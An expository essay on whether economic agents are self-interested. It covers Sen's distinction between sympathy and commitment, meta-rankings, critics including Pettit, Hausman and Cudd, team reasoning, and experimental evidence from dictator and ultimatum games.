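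Even this reply needs a rule about which differences between options count. Suppose that Jack prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which breaks transitivity. Someone defending him could say that X when the alternative is Y and X when the alternative is Z are two different options, which would make his preferences transitive. Without a rule, almost any inconsistency will disappear if we divide the options finely enough. Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Hausman accepts that some such rule is necessary, but to apply it we must already have a view about what it is rational to care about. A guest who declines the last apple out of good manners, but would take one from a full bowl, seems to have a good reason to treat the two cases differently.

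Most of the content comes from further assumptions about what people prefer. Suppose Ann learns what Bob has done before she chooses, and she cooperates if he has cooperated and defects if he has defected. Many decent people would do the same. But under the formula in the table, the first choice requires a weight of more than 2/3 and the second a weight of less than 1/4. No weight meets both conditions, so her behaviour refutes the formula.

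Her behaviour does not refute the claim that she maximizes a utility function. We can give mutual cooperation a utility of 4, exploiting Bob 3, mutual defection 2, and being exploited by him 1. These numbers represent a complete and transitive ranking, and she acts on it. The testable assumption was that she values Bob's pounds at a fixed rate, whatever he has done.

An economist could respond by adding a term to the utility function for returning good with good and bad with bad. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, warns that enough such terms can make any behaviour consistent. He argues that whether this is more than a "tautological exercise" depends on whether the utility function also predicts what people do in new situations. A function fitted to Ann's choices in one game should help predict how she will play another.

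Binmore thinks the formulas that include concern for others have failed this test. Somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory, but cooperation falls as they gain experience. He suspects that newcomers follow a social norm they learned in everyday life, where people meet again and can punish those who let them down. A utility function that gives weight to other people fits the newcomers' first choices as well as the norm does, but mispredicts their later ones. Lehtinen points out that an unconscious norm is as much a psychological hypothesis as a concern for others, so revealed preference gives no reason to favour the norm.

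The economist Gintis (2005) disagrees with Binmore about what people's utility functions contain. He holds that people do care about other players' payoffs and about how the game proceeds. He also says the evidence supports the "thin" concept of rationality, which assumes only consistent preferences, so he and Binmore agree about what a utility function is.

In *Rational Decisions* (2009), Binmore welcomes the charge that the basic theory is a tautology, asking "what could be better when one's aim is to find an uncontroversial framework?" He follows David Hume, who held that reason serves our passions and that it would not be irrational to prefer the destruction of the universe to scratching one's finger. Binmore admits that, as a result, the theory can't model everything. For example, it can't represent people who decide to change their own basic preferences by taking up new habits. He even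 says that it is not useful to model inexperienced players as maximizing anything.

Those who give this reply concede that utility maximization is not evidence for self-interest, since the theory fits people with other preferences just as well, and that nobody can test the theory without assumptions about what people want. Suppose an experimenter runs a game with money payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, assumes that the players care only about their own money, and finds that many cooperate. Lehtinen explains that at least one of three things must be wrong: her assumption about what the players want, the assumption that they are rational, or the method for predicting how rational players behave. If she assumes that the method is correct and uses the choices to work out how much the players care about each other, she cannot also use those choices to test the method.

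## Sen's view: sympathy and commitment

Economists who assume that people are self-interested and those who say that a utility function only records preferences both describe a person by a single ranking of her options. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought that one ranking was not enough. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he argued that people often act for reasons other than their own welfare, and that economists overlook this because they use the same ranking to describe a person's choices and her welfare.

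### Why economists assumed egoism

Sen began with Edgeworth's first principle of economics, that every agent is motivated only by self-interest. Edgeworth himself thought most people were impure egoists, so Sen asked why he had spent so much time and talent working out the consequences of an assumption he believed to be false.

Edgeworth assumed self-interest partly because he thought it was close enough to the truth in war and trade. Sen replied that Edgeworth had ruled out only one alternative to egoism, concern for everybody's happiness. But people also act for their families, friends, neighbours, colleagues and social class. A striker who turns down a private offer from his employer because his workmates are still on strike is neither an egoist nor a utilitarian. These loyalties matter in negotiations, which were Edgeworth's subject.

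Edgeworth was also answering the old philosophical question of whether egoists could bring about the general good. He showed that, under certain assumptions, competitive markets lead to an outcome that no group of traders could improve on by trading only among themselves. Sen was not very impressed, since a person who starts with no property may still end up poor. But he accepted the result as a correct answer to Edgeworth's question, which is about egoists and so doesn't depend on real people's motives. Sen saw the same kind of question in a leading textbook by Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn, who wanted to know whether an economy run on greed "could" produce order. He thought economists had taken their picture of human beings from this question without checking whether the picture was realistic.

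### The rational fool

Economists can also make everyone an egoist by definition. If utility just summarizes a person's choices, as Samuelson proposed, then anyone who chooses consistently maximizes her own utility, even if she is what Sen called "a raving altruist". Borrowing the distinction between tax avoidance and tax evasion, Sen said that Arrow and Hahn had avoided the question of whether people are egoists, while economists who rely on this definition were evading it.

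Inconsistent choices would refute the theory, but Sen pointed out that inconsistency is hard to detect in daily life. If a man orders fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday from the same menu, he may just like variety. If he changes his order a year later, his tastes may have changed. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but so far unfalsified, and some who thought it plainly false.

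When economists study shopping, they usually make a person's utility depend only on what she buys for herself or her family. Sen pointed out that they do this because her own purchases are all she directly controls in a shop, not because anyone has discovered that she cares about nothing else.

Sen's main complaint is that economists use a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, reflect her interests, represent her welfare and sum up her view of what ought to happen. Suppose a doctor volunteers to work in an epidemic because she thinks she should, though she would be safer and happier at home. If we have only one ranking for her, we must either say that going is best for her or leave out the fact that it is not.

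Sen thought utility theory made people too simple, though critics often complain that it makes them more complicated than they are. He argued that someone who had no use for the distinctions between his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done, and his actual choices would be a fool, however consistent those choices were. Sen called him the "rational fool decked in the glory of his one all-purpose preference ordering".

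### Torture, apples and remorse

To describe people better, Sen distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. Suppose someone learns that a government is torturing prisoners. She feels sympathy if this makes her sick, because her concern for the prisoners then affects her own welfare. Commitment is when she feels no worse but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to act to stop it. Sen also used "sympathy" for the opposite feeling, as when a rival's success makes someone miserable.

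Sen wrote that behaviour based on sympathy is "in an important sense egoistic". A sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure and pained by their pain, so she can make herself better off by helping them. If she helps the prisoners to stop feeling sick, she is looking after her own welfare. But someone may feel sympathy and help for another reason, so Sen counted an action as based on sympathy only if the person would not have done it without the comfort she gets from others' welfare.

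Sen defined commitment in two ways. On the narrower definition, a person acts from commitment when she chooses an option that she believes will be worse for her own welfare than another available to her. Someone who harms himself by mistake is therefore not showing commitment. If a person is unsure what will happen, we compare the expected welfare from each option.

The wider definition also covers people who do what is best for their own welfare, but for some other reason. Suppose a woman finds a wallet and returns it. Keeping the money would have added 6 units to her welfare, but remorse would have taken away 8, so she is better off returning it. On the narrower definition, this is not commitment. But suppose she would still have returned it if remorse had taken away only 2 units, so that keeping it would have left her 4 units better off. Then she acted from a sense of duty, and her act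 is commitment on the wider definition. Sen admitted that this is difficult to check, because people do not always know what they would have done in other circumstances.

He also told a story about two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B immediately takes the large one. A complains that this is unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the small one, of course. B replies that A has no reason to complain, since that is the apple he got.

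If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, B is right, because A would have enjoyed B's pleasure in the large apple and can enjoy it just as much now. His anger suggests he would have taken the small apple out of politeness or fairness, even though he wanted the large one. Sen therefore thought A's hypothetical choice probably came from commitment.

In a chapter on norms, Peacock discusses Geoffrey Brennan's doubts that the story shows what commitment is. It is weaker evidence than the torture case, because A might have had a self-interested reason to take the small apple. For example, he might have wanted credit for his generosity and been angry that B had deprived him of the chance to show it. The story does show that people can care about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself, since A would have ended up with the small apple either way.

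### Where commitment matters

Sen conceded that commitment has little to do with most shopping. It might lead someone to boycott South African avocados, but such cases are unusual. He thought it mattered much more for public goods, such as street lighting, which many people can use at once.

Suppose a street lamp costs 1,000 pounds and would give each of 100 residents 15 pounds' worth of benefit. The total benefit would be 1,500 pounds, so the lamp is worth building. The council asks the residents what the lamp is worth to them and charges them in proportion to their answers. Each resident can pay less by giving a lower figure. If they all say 5 pounds, the total is only 500, and the council does not build the lamp. Economists have designed payment schemes that make it profitable to tell the truth. Sen objected to the assumption behind these schemes that people will lie whenever they gain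 by it.

Sen illustrated the assumption of self-interest with a stranger who asks a local man the way to the railway station. "There," says the man, pointing instead to the post office, and he asks the stranger to post a letter for him on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and look for valuables. Most people do not behave like this, even when they would never meet the other person again. Sen concluded that people do not always give the answer that maximizes their personal gain, and that a theory of behavior has to allow for this.

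Sen made a similar point about voting. One vote hardly ever changes the result of a large election, so anyone who has to go to any trouble to vote can usually expect to lose by it, but many people vote anyway. He thought they might want to record their true preference. He also argued that employers cannot supervise workers closely enough to reward all their effort, so firms depend on workers who do more than the incentives require. He suspected that economists had so little to say about Britain's economic troubles in the 1970s partly because they neglected this.

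These examples show that people often pass up material gains, but they do not all show commitment in Sen's sense. A person may give honest directions because lying would make her uncomfortable, and a voter may enjoy voting. To identify commitment, we would have to know whether they would do the same even if it made them feel worse.

Commitment is not always admirable. Sen noted that people often act for a class or a community, and thought that rejecting egoism does not make human beings "excessively noble". He suggested that firms that quietly avoid undercutting each other may rely on mutual trust and a sense of responsibility, although their customers pay more as a result. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, adds that some commitments are morally suspect because of what they do to the person who has them, as when oppressed people come to believe they deserve to be second-class citizens.

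### Two kinds of sympathy

Sen thought sympathy was easier to analyse than commitment, and later writers have mostly taken it for granted. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that many of them have described it ambiguously or wrongly. Fabienne Peter and Hans Bernhard Schmid, for example, write that a person acts from sympathy when other people's fortunes affect her own welfare. Peacock objects that this leaves the person's aim unclear. She might want to help others and feel better as a side effect, or she might help them only to feel better.

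Peacock separates two kinds of sympathy that Sen did not name. *Contemplative sympathy* is just a feeling, such as a man's happiness on hearing that his friend has recovered from an illness. The man has not acted, so we cannot ask what motivated him. *Active sympathy* involves doing something that benefits another person and thereby oneself. It depends on contemplative sympathy, because a person must notice that the other is better off before being pleased about it.

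On Peacock's reading, an action is based on sympathy only if it benefits both someone else and the person who does it, and that person would not have done it without the prospect of benefiting. Only actions can be egoistic on this reading, so the man's happiness at his friend's recovery is not selfish. This is a useful correction, because readers can easily take Sen to mean that caring about others is itself a form of egoism.

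Peacock also argues that someone who acts from sympathy need not be trying to *maximize* her own welfare. Elizabeth Anderson had read Sen as saying that such a person is trying to do this. Peacock replies that Sen wrote only that sympathetic action may "help" a person to pursue her own utility or make her feel better off. Sen's wording is weak evidence for Peacock's reading, since Sen may just have been writing informally.

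If Peacock is right, however, one act could seem to be based on both sympathy and commitment. Suppose a woman would get 10 units of welfare from going to a concert, 7 from visiting a sick friend and 5 from staying at home. She visits her friend because she expects to feel better if she does. She is aiming at her own welfare, so this looks like sympathy. But she has also chosen an option that she knows is worse for her than the concert, which fits Sen's narrower definition of commitment. Peacock solves this by classifying acts by their reasons instead of their effects on welfare. The woman acts from sympathy if she goes to feel better, and from commitment if she has a moral reason that would have been enough without any benefit to her.

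This solves the problem, but it leaves no obvious place for ordinary affection. Many people visit a sick friend because they are fond of him, not to cheer themselves up or to act on a moral principle. Philip Pettit, another of Sen's readers, allows for this by describing a kind of altruism in which a friend's welfare matters to us in much the same way as our own. We feel good when he does well, but we don't help him for the sake of that feeling. Sen later distinguished an altruism in which the other person's well-being "remains a separate concern". Peacock counts this as commitment, which is reasonable if commitment means any motive other than one's own welfare, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of the word.

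### Three assumptions about self-interest

In 1985 Sen divided the economist's idea of self-interest into three assumptions, which *Identity and Commitment* (Davis 2004) explains. *Self-centered welfare* means that a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and other features of her own life, so she feels neither sympathy nor antipathy toward others. *Self-welfare goal* means that her only goal is to maximize her own welfare. *Self-goal choice* means that she bases every choice entirely on pursuing her own goals, whatever they are.

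| Assumption | Does sympathy break it? | Does commitment break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centered welfare | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Self-welfare goal | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Self-goal choice | No | Sometimes, according to Sen |

The person who feels sick about the prisoners' torture violates the assumption of self-centered welfare, because her welfare depends partly on what happens to them. Her only goal may still be her own welfare. The person who feels no worse but tries to stop the torture violates the assumption of self-welfare goal, because she wants something besides her own welfare, even though her welfare may still depend only on her own life.

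These distinctions help sort out the earlier disagreements. Gauthier's perfectly competitive market needed something like self-centered welfare. The mother in Stigler's example violates self-welfare goal if nursing her sick child makes her own life go worse, although Stigler called her self-interested. The woman who would rather a stranger had the 10 pounds also violates it, but she satisfies self-goal choice because relieving his need is one of her own goals.

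Economists can drop the assumption of self-centered welfare fairly easily. Sen noted that sympathy is an externality, an effect on someone outside a transaction, and that economists could allow for it without changing the basic structure of their models. Commitment causes more trouble because, in Sen's words, it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". We can no longer infer from the doctor's decision to volunteer that volunteering makes her better off.

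Whether commitment also requires us to give up the idea that people maximize a utility function depends on self-goal choice, the assumption that people's choices pursue only their own goals. Cudd points out that economists can still describe a committed person as maximizing something, provided the commitment is one of her own goals. Sen (2005), in *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, argues that people can also follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include other people's good.

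### Rankings of rankings

John Harsanyi had already given each person two preference rankings. Her "subjective" preferences are the ones she actually has, and her "ethical" preferences are the ones she would have if she considered only what was best for society from an impartial standpoint. Sen thought this was an improvement on a single ranking, but that it did not fit someone who makes sacrifices for her neighbourhood or her class, because she is neither being impartial nor pursuing her own welfare.

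Sen proposed that we consider several rankings of the same options and then rank those rankings. Suppose that a woman has 10 pounds, which she can keep, give to her brother or give to famine relief. We might describe her with four rankings:

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most moral, in her view | Famine relief | Brother | Keep |
| The one she acts on | Brother | Famine relief | Keep |
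| Her own welfare | Brother | Keep | Famine relief |
| Her own welfare, leaving out sympathy | Keep | Brother | Famine relief |

Sympathy accounts for the difference between the last two rows. Giving the money to her brother is best for her because his pleasure makes her happy. We see commitment by comparing the second row with the third. If her brother does not need the money, she gives it to famine relief, although she would be better off keeping it.

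She can also judge the rankings themselves. The table lists them from most to least moral in her view, so she thinks the way she acts is better than pursuing only her own welfare, but not as good as it could be. Sen called an ordering of this kind a *meta-ranking*. Three options can be ranked in six ways, not counting ties, and she need not have a view about all six. Sen expected many people's meta-rankings to be incomplete.

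A meta-ranking need not be about morality. Someone may wish that she liked vegetarian food more, or smoking less. *Amartya Sen's commitments*, a blog post on the essay, suggests that such a wish can change what a person does. She may order the vegetarian dish because she would like to be someone who prefers it, even though she still prefers lamb.

By watching someone's choices, we could at best learn the ranking she acts on. To learn her other rankings we would have to ask her, and Sen thought economists should. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had used lotteries to measure how much better one option is for someone than another, and Sen found a way to do it without them. Suppose a concert would be far better for a man than a film, and a film only slightly better than staying in. We show him two incorrect rankings, one that swaps the concert and the film and one that swaps the film and staying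 in, and ask which is closer to the truth. He will pick the second, because it gets only a small difference wrong. With enough such answers, we could measure the gaps as precisely as we liked. Sen credited this result to discussions with Ken Binmore, who later became a leading defender of starting from choices instead.

Sen also applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Many people cooperate in laboratory versions of the game, and the game theorists Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had suggested that these players were not sophisticated enough to see that defecting was the only rational strategy. Sen thought they might be more sophisticated than the theory allows. A player may ask what preferences she would like the other player to have, and then consider, on what Sen called Kantian grounds, having those preferences herself or acting as if she did.

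Suppose Ann and Bob play for the same sums as before and care only about their own money. Ann would like Bob to be the kind of person who ranks mutual cooperation above exploiting her, so she decides to act as if she ranked mutual cooperation first. Bob reasons in the same way. If each expects the other to cooperate, both do, and they get 3 pounds each instead of 1. Sen stresses that such players do better even by their true preferences, as Peacock notes in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on Sen. An economist who saw only their choices would wrongly conclude that Ann and Bob do not want the extra 2 pounds each could get by exploiting the other.

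This argument does not give a selfish person a reason to cooperate. If Ann cares only about money, she does best if Bob acts on the generous ranking while she acts on the selfish one, and her choice has no effect on his. She wishes Bob were cooperative, but she will cooperate herself only if she accepts the moral principle that she should act as she would want others to act. Sen did not claim to derive that principle from self-interest. He used rankings of rankings to describe someone who accepts it, and he left open how many people do.

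## Whether acting from commitment is still maximizing one's own utility

A doctor who volunteers in an epidemic when she would be better off at home is not maximizing her own welfare, but she could still be maximizing her own utility if she prefers to go. Sen gave two reasons to doubt that commitment can always be explained this way. First, good manners can lead people to make choices that no simple utility function fits. Second, he thought that some committed people are not pursuing their own goals at all.

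### The last apple

Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) gives the example of a guest who is passed a fruit basket with one apple left. She would like the apple but takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

No assignment of utilities to "apple" and "nothing" fits both of her choices. When the basket holds one apple, she takes nothing, which requires u(nothing) to be greater than u(apple). When it holds two, she takes an apple, which requires u(apple) to be greater than u(nothing).

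Let *x* be taking nothing, *y* an apple and *z* another apple. She chooses *x* from {x, y} and *y* from {x, y, z}. This violates a condition that Sen had called *alpha*, also known as contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a large set still be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Sen's illustration was that if the world champion in some game is a Pakistani, he must also be the champion of Pakistan. The guest's choices also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, since she takes nothing when she could have taken *y*, and takes only *y* when she could have taken nothing.

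Sen did not conclude that the guest is irrational, because her choices would be a mistake for someone who only wanted fruit but not for a polite person. He argued that we therefore can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. Economists who start from choices had hoped to do without these.

Another of his examples looks similar but is easier to explain as utility maximization. A man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would have learned something about his host from the offer. Suppose that tea in a house without cocaine has a utility of 10 for him, staying at home 6, tea in a house with cocaine 2, and taking cocaine 0. If he thinks there is a 90% chance that the house has none, tea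 has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so he goes. If the host offers cocaine, tea is worth only 2, so he stays at home. Only his beliefs change, not his preferences. The guest in the apple example, by contrast, learns nothing about apples or her host from seeing a second apple.

### Repairing the utility function

The easiest way to reconcile the guest's choices with utility maximization is to describe her options more fully. Taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple and leaving another. A utility of 0 for taking the last apple, 1 for taking nothing, and 2 for taking an apple and leaving another then fits both her choices. Nobody can check the whole ranking directly, because no basket offers her both the last apple and an apple that isn't the last.

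Sen preferred to let a person's ranking depend on the menu of options. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he argued that someone who ranks the same two things differently when the menu changes can still choose what ranks highest each time. He also thought a ranking could depend on who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush over and take it. In a similar example that Cudd discusses, people take turns picking from a basket of apples and mangoes, and one mango is left. The last person to pick can take it without seeming greedy, but the person before him may leave it.

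Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, model the guest's manners separately from her ranking, which still places an apple above nothing. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm rules out on that menu. "Don't take the last apple" is a list with one pair, which rules out *y* when the menu is {x, y}. The guest then chooses the option she ranks highest among those that remain.

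| Repair | One apple in the basket | Two apples in the basket |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the options more fully | Nothing 1, the last apple 0 | Nothing 1, an apple with another left 2 |
| Let the ranking depend on the menu | Nothing 1, apple 0 | Nothing 0, apple 1 |
| Add a norm to a fixed ranking | Nothing 0, apple 1 but ruled out | Nothing 0, apple 1 |

All three models predict the same choices but describe the guest's preferences differently. If we describe the options more fully, or let her ranking depend on the menu, a guest who leaves the last apple gets the option she ranks highest. If we instead add a norm that limits what she may choose, she gets the option she ranks lower, because manners keep her from taking the one she wants. We can't tell from her choices which model is right.

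The repairs also work for every possible pattern of behaviour, which is the plainest form of the charge that the theory is empty. Suppose a man, for no reason at all, picks the red tie out of two ties, the blue one out of three, and the red one again out of four. We can call his options "the red tie out of two", "the blue tie out of three" and so on, and give the ones he picks a utility of 1 and the others 0. No option then appears on two menus, so condition alpha, which compares the same option on different menus, can never fail. Menu-dependent rankings fit him just as easily, and so does a norm, if it may rule out everything he doesn't pick.

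Bossert and Suzumura don't defend arbitrary norms, and their theory does rule out some choices once we fix the norm. If the only rule is against taking the last apple, no ranking fits the choices of a guest who takes an apple from a basket of two but refuses one from a basket of three. Broome's rule about which differences count restricts fuller descriptions in the same way. Applying these restrictions requires knowing something about manners, so Sen is right that consistency can't be judged from choices alone. We can still claim that the guest maximizes a utility function, provided we are willing to say what she cares about before we write the function down.

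### Whose goal is it?

Sen's more radical claim, which denies self-goal choice, is that a committed person may not be pursuing her own goals. This is stronger than saying that people care about others. Philip Pettit, one of Sen's critics on this point, distinguished two things that commitment might do. *Goal-modifying* commitment leads a person to revise her own goals after noticing what other people are trying to achieve and how her behaviour affects them. *Goal-displacing* commitment leaves her goals as they were, but she acts instead on someone else's goals, a group's goals, or an impartial moral norm.

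Utility theory can easily accommodate goal-modifying commitment. If the doctor has come to want her patients to recover, her utility function now includes their recovery along with her own safety, and she maximizes this new function.

Goal-displacing commitment is harder to reconcile with maximizing one's own utility. Sen's example is the trustee, who acts for someone else. A trustee might manage a fund for a young man who wants to spend it all on racing cars. The trustee thinks racing is a waste of money, but he works hard to make the fund grow and pays out what the young man asks for. It seems natural to say that he is acting on the young man's goals and not his own.

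Pettit replies that the trustee made the goal his own by taking on the job. On the usual philosophical account, an agent acts to achieve its goals in the light of its beliefs. If the young man's wishes played no part in what the trustee was trying to do, they could not explain why he phoned the broker. If they did play a part, then serving them is one of his goals. Cudd puts this as a dilemma. Either the commitment moves the person from outside, in which case what happens is not really her action, or it moves her from inside, in which case it has not displaced her goals.

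The reply is convincing up to a point, but Pettit's trustee adopts a peculiar goal. He wants to do his duty to the young man, not to see him race cars, and he would stop caring about the cars once he resigned.

### Sen's answer

Sen kept to his claim, saying that living among other people gives us reasons to consider their goals as well as our own. In his example from *The Idea of Justice* (2009), you are in the window seat of a plane on a sunny day with the shade up. The man beside you asks you to pull it down so he can see his screen and play a computer game. You think the game is silly and that he would do better to read the news, but you pull the shade down.

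You don't share the man's goal, and you may even think it would be better if he failed to achieve it, but you think it is up to him how he spends the flight. Sen took this to show that a person who doesn't act solely on her own goals need not have adopted anyone else's. She may just be limiting how far she pursues her own, to leave room for other people's.

This avoids one half of the dilemma, since nobody has to be moved by a stranger's goal. A defender of self-goal choice will say that you do have a goal here, which is to behave considerately. One can use "goal" this way, but then it covers any consideration a person acts on, and acting on anything else becomes impossible by definition. Defining "selfish" as acting on one's own desires likewise makes every action selfish.

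*Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2007) collects essays on Sen's claims by thirteen philosophers and economists and ends with his response, *Rational Choice: Discipline, Brand Name, and Substance*. Sen separated the study of rational choice from the theory that had come to be known by that name, which equates rationality with the intelligent pursuit of self-interest. For Sen, rationality requires a person to subject her choices, goals, and values to reasoned scrutiny, but it does not require her to have any particular kind of goal or to act only on goals.

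It is less clear whether Sen thought such a person still maximizes something. Elizabeth Anderson, who was more sympathetic to Sen than Pettit was, wrote in 2001 that he had described a kind of behaviour that has nothing to do with satisfying preferences. Sen replied that she had misunderstood how broad the idea of maximizing could be. In a 1986 article, however, he had proposed "correspondence-rationality". On this view, a choice is rational if the person would not reject it on reflection, and she might not be maximizing anything, all things considered. Cudd takes this as support for the radical reading. The garden party and fruit basket examples support the moderate one, because Sen showed how to represent both guests as choosing what ranks highest.

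### Reasoning as "we"

Anderson thought that Sen needed to explain why it is rational to act on a commitment if doing so doesn't satisfy one's preferences. Her own explanation starts with who is deciding. If Ann thinks of herself only as an individual, she asks what she should do, given what Bob is likely to do. If she thinks of herself and Bob as members of a group, she asks what they should do together, and then does her part. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, "we should both cooperate" is a sensible answer to the group's question, while "I should defect" doesn't answer it.

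Hans Bernhard Schmid uses a similar idea to defend Sen against the charge of talking nonsense. In the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), he grants that nobody can pursue another individual's goal without making it her own. But he argues that some goals are shared, and that a shared goal is not a collection of individual ones. If two friends are carrying a piano upstairs, the goal belongs to both of them together, so each is acting on a goal that is not "his own" in the sense that self-goal choice requires.

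Someone could object that each friend has the individual goal that the two of them get the piano upstairs. A game that Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden discuss in the 2007 volume shows why this account may be incomplete. Ann and Bob are raising money for the same charity, and each must press button A or B without talking to the other. The charity gets 10 pounds if both press A, 5 pounds if both press B, and nothing if they press different buttons.

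Ann and Bob want exactly the same thing, so changing their goals can't help them. If Ann thinks Bob will press A with probability p, pressing A has an expected value of 10p and pressing B has an expected value of 5(1 − p), so she should press A when p is more than 1/3. But if she expects him to press B, she should press B too. Bob is in the same position, and their utility functions don't determine what either should expect the other to do. Yet almost everybody can see that they should press A. Someone who asks "What should we do?" can answer at once, because both pressing A is the best combination for the charity. Gold and Sugden call this way of thinking *team reasoning*.

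Game theorists can get the same result by assuming that players expect each other to aim for whatever is best for everyone. The two explanations differ when Ann has doubts about Bob. If she thinks there is only a 1 in 5 chance that he will press A, then pressing A has an expected value of 2 pounds and pressing B has an expected value of 4 pounds. A person who maximizes expected utility presses B. Someone who does her part in the best plan for the group might still press A, and neither her own goals nor Bob's would explain her choice.

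### Commitments that people do not notice

Cudd tries to make room for goal-displacing commitment while keeping the idea that people act for themselves. She describes five ways a commitment can explain what someone does, three of which fit utility maximization. A person may keep her promises to build a reputation, or bind herself in advance, like a smoker who throws away a full pack. She may choose a principle and follow it, or embrace a moral duty as one of her goals.

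The other two don't fit. In one, a person acts on her group's preferences as if they were her own. In the other, she follows a convention that she never decided to follow. Cudd gives the example of Anil, a student who chooses a mango. If he is cooking for a fundraising dinner and wants to impress his girlfriend with authentic Indian food, he is pursuing a goal. If he takes the mango because he habitually cooks the food of his homeland, he is expressing who he is but has no aim beyond making dinner.

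Cudd calls commitments of this kind *tacit*, because people act on them without being aware of them. To count such behaviour as action, she widens the idea of agency to cover anyone who responds to norms, including norms they have absorbed and never think about. This describes much of what people do, but it is less help with Sen's own examples, because the trustee and the passenger on the plane know what they are doing and why, rather than acting from habit.

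### One ranking that takes in everything

Like Sen, Daniel Hausman rejects revealed preference, but he argued in 2005 that economists should keep a single notion of preference. On his account, a preference is a ranking that already reflects everything the person considers relevant, including her comfort, affections, manners and duties. The doctor therefore prefers to volunteer, whether she does so from sympathy, commitment or hope of a medal. To learn which, we have to study how she formed that ranking.

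Hausman's proposal has a practical advantage over Sen's several rankings. If economists use separate rankings for welfare, morality and choice, they need a further theory about which one a person will act on. They don't need that theory with Hausman's ranking, because it is the one she acts on, given her beliefs.

Hausman's view of preferences has the drawback that a person's ranking may not show a conflict he feels. A trustee investing a young man's money as instructed might say, "I'd rather invest this in a hospital, but it isn't my money." In Hausman's sense he prefers to obey the young man, so "rather" must reflect only some of the things he cares about. The conflict then appears only in an explanation of how he formed his ranking. Economists who leave that explanation to psychologists will miss the conflict, as Sen feared. Hausman responds that economists should study how people form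 preferences.

### What the disagreement is about

This dispute is partly about words. Hausman and Sen can agree that the guest likes apples, that manners stop her from taking the last one, and that she knows she is giving something up. Hausman says she prefers to take nothing, while Sen can say she prefers the apple but leaves it. The two descriptions differ only in whether "prefer" covers manners, and no observation of the guest would favour either.

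The same is largely true of the trustee's goals. Pettit is right if a goal is the trustee's own whenever he acts on it, because acting on somebody else's goals is then impossible by definition. Sen is right if a goal is his own only when he cares about the result for itself, because trustees then act on other people's goals every day. We can find out what this trustee cares about by seeing what he does after he resigns. If he still sends the young racer money, he has adopted the racer's goal, but if he never thinks of him again, he was doing his duty. He isn't selfish in either case, and neither Pettit nor Hausman says he is.

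Whether people weigh their commitments against other things is a question of fact, and expected utility can represent their preferences only if they do. Suppose a trustee ranks doing his duty and finding 10 pounds above simply doing his duty, and ranks both above betraying his trust. If he has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, he must accept some sufficiently small risk of betrayal for the 10 pounds. Set the utility of duty with 10 pounds at 1 and of betrayal at 0. A gamble that gives betrayal with probability q, and otherwise duty with 10 pounds, is then worth 1 − q. If he refuses every such gamble, however small q is, simply doing his duty must be worth at least 1. But it must also be worth less than 1, since he would like the 10 pounds. He therefore violates the continuity axiom, and no utility function represents his preferences by expected value.

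A trustee who turns down every bribe does not thereby show that his commitment is absolute. His utility for money may level off, so that no sum is worth a certain betrayal. We would have to see how he treats small risks of failing the people he serves. Everyday behavior is evidence against absolute commitments, since conscientious trustees take holidays and leave files with clerks, although either could lead to such a failure. Some of them may still rule out deliberate betrayal completely while accepting the risk of an accidental one. To test that, we would have to vary the odds and the stakes and see whether they ever find a deliberate breach acceptable.

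Team reasoning also implies that some people will press A even when they say they expect their partner to press B. An experimenter could test this by asking players what they expect, rewarding accurate answers, and comparing the answers with what they press. If people always choose the best reply to their stated expectations, changed goals and beliefs are enough to explain commitment, and Pettit's goal-modifying reading covers all of it.

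No experiment would settle Anderson's question of whether it is rational to act on a principle that serves none of one's desires. *Identity Commitment and Morality* (2016) compares Sen with Anderson and Christine Korsgaard and places him between Hume and Kant. Hume held that reason serves the passions, so a follower of his will say that the trustee either has some desire to keep his word or is making a mistake. Kant held that a principle can give a person a reason to act even if it satisfies none of her desires. On that view, the trustee's reason is that he gave his word, and he would still have that reason even if he wished he had never taken the job.

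## What experiments show about selfishness in people

To test Stigler's prediction that self-interest usually wins, economists have given thousands of people money and let them decide how much a stranger gets. Most of these experiments use one of three games.

### Three games

In the *dictator game*, one player divides a sum of money with a stranger, who has no say. A dictator interested only in money would keep everything. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis found that dictators gave away about 28% on average and more than a third gave nothing. People give less when nobody can find out what they did. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) cites two studies in which even the experimenters could not tell who had given what, and dictators gave an average of 9.2% in one and 15% in the other.

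In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any amount above zero, so a proposer who also cares only about money, and knows this about the responder, offers as little as possible. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) collects 875 offers from seven countries. Of these, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and under 4% were below 20%. Indonesians who played for three months' income behaved much the same.

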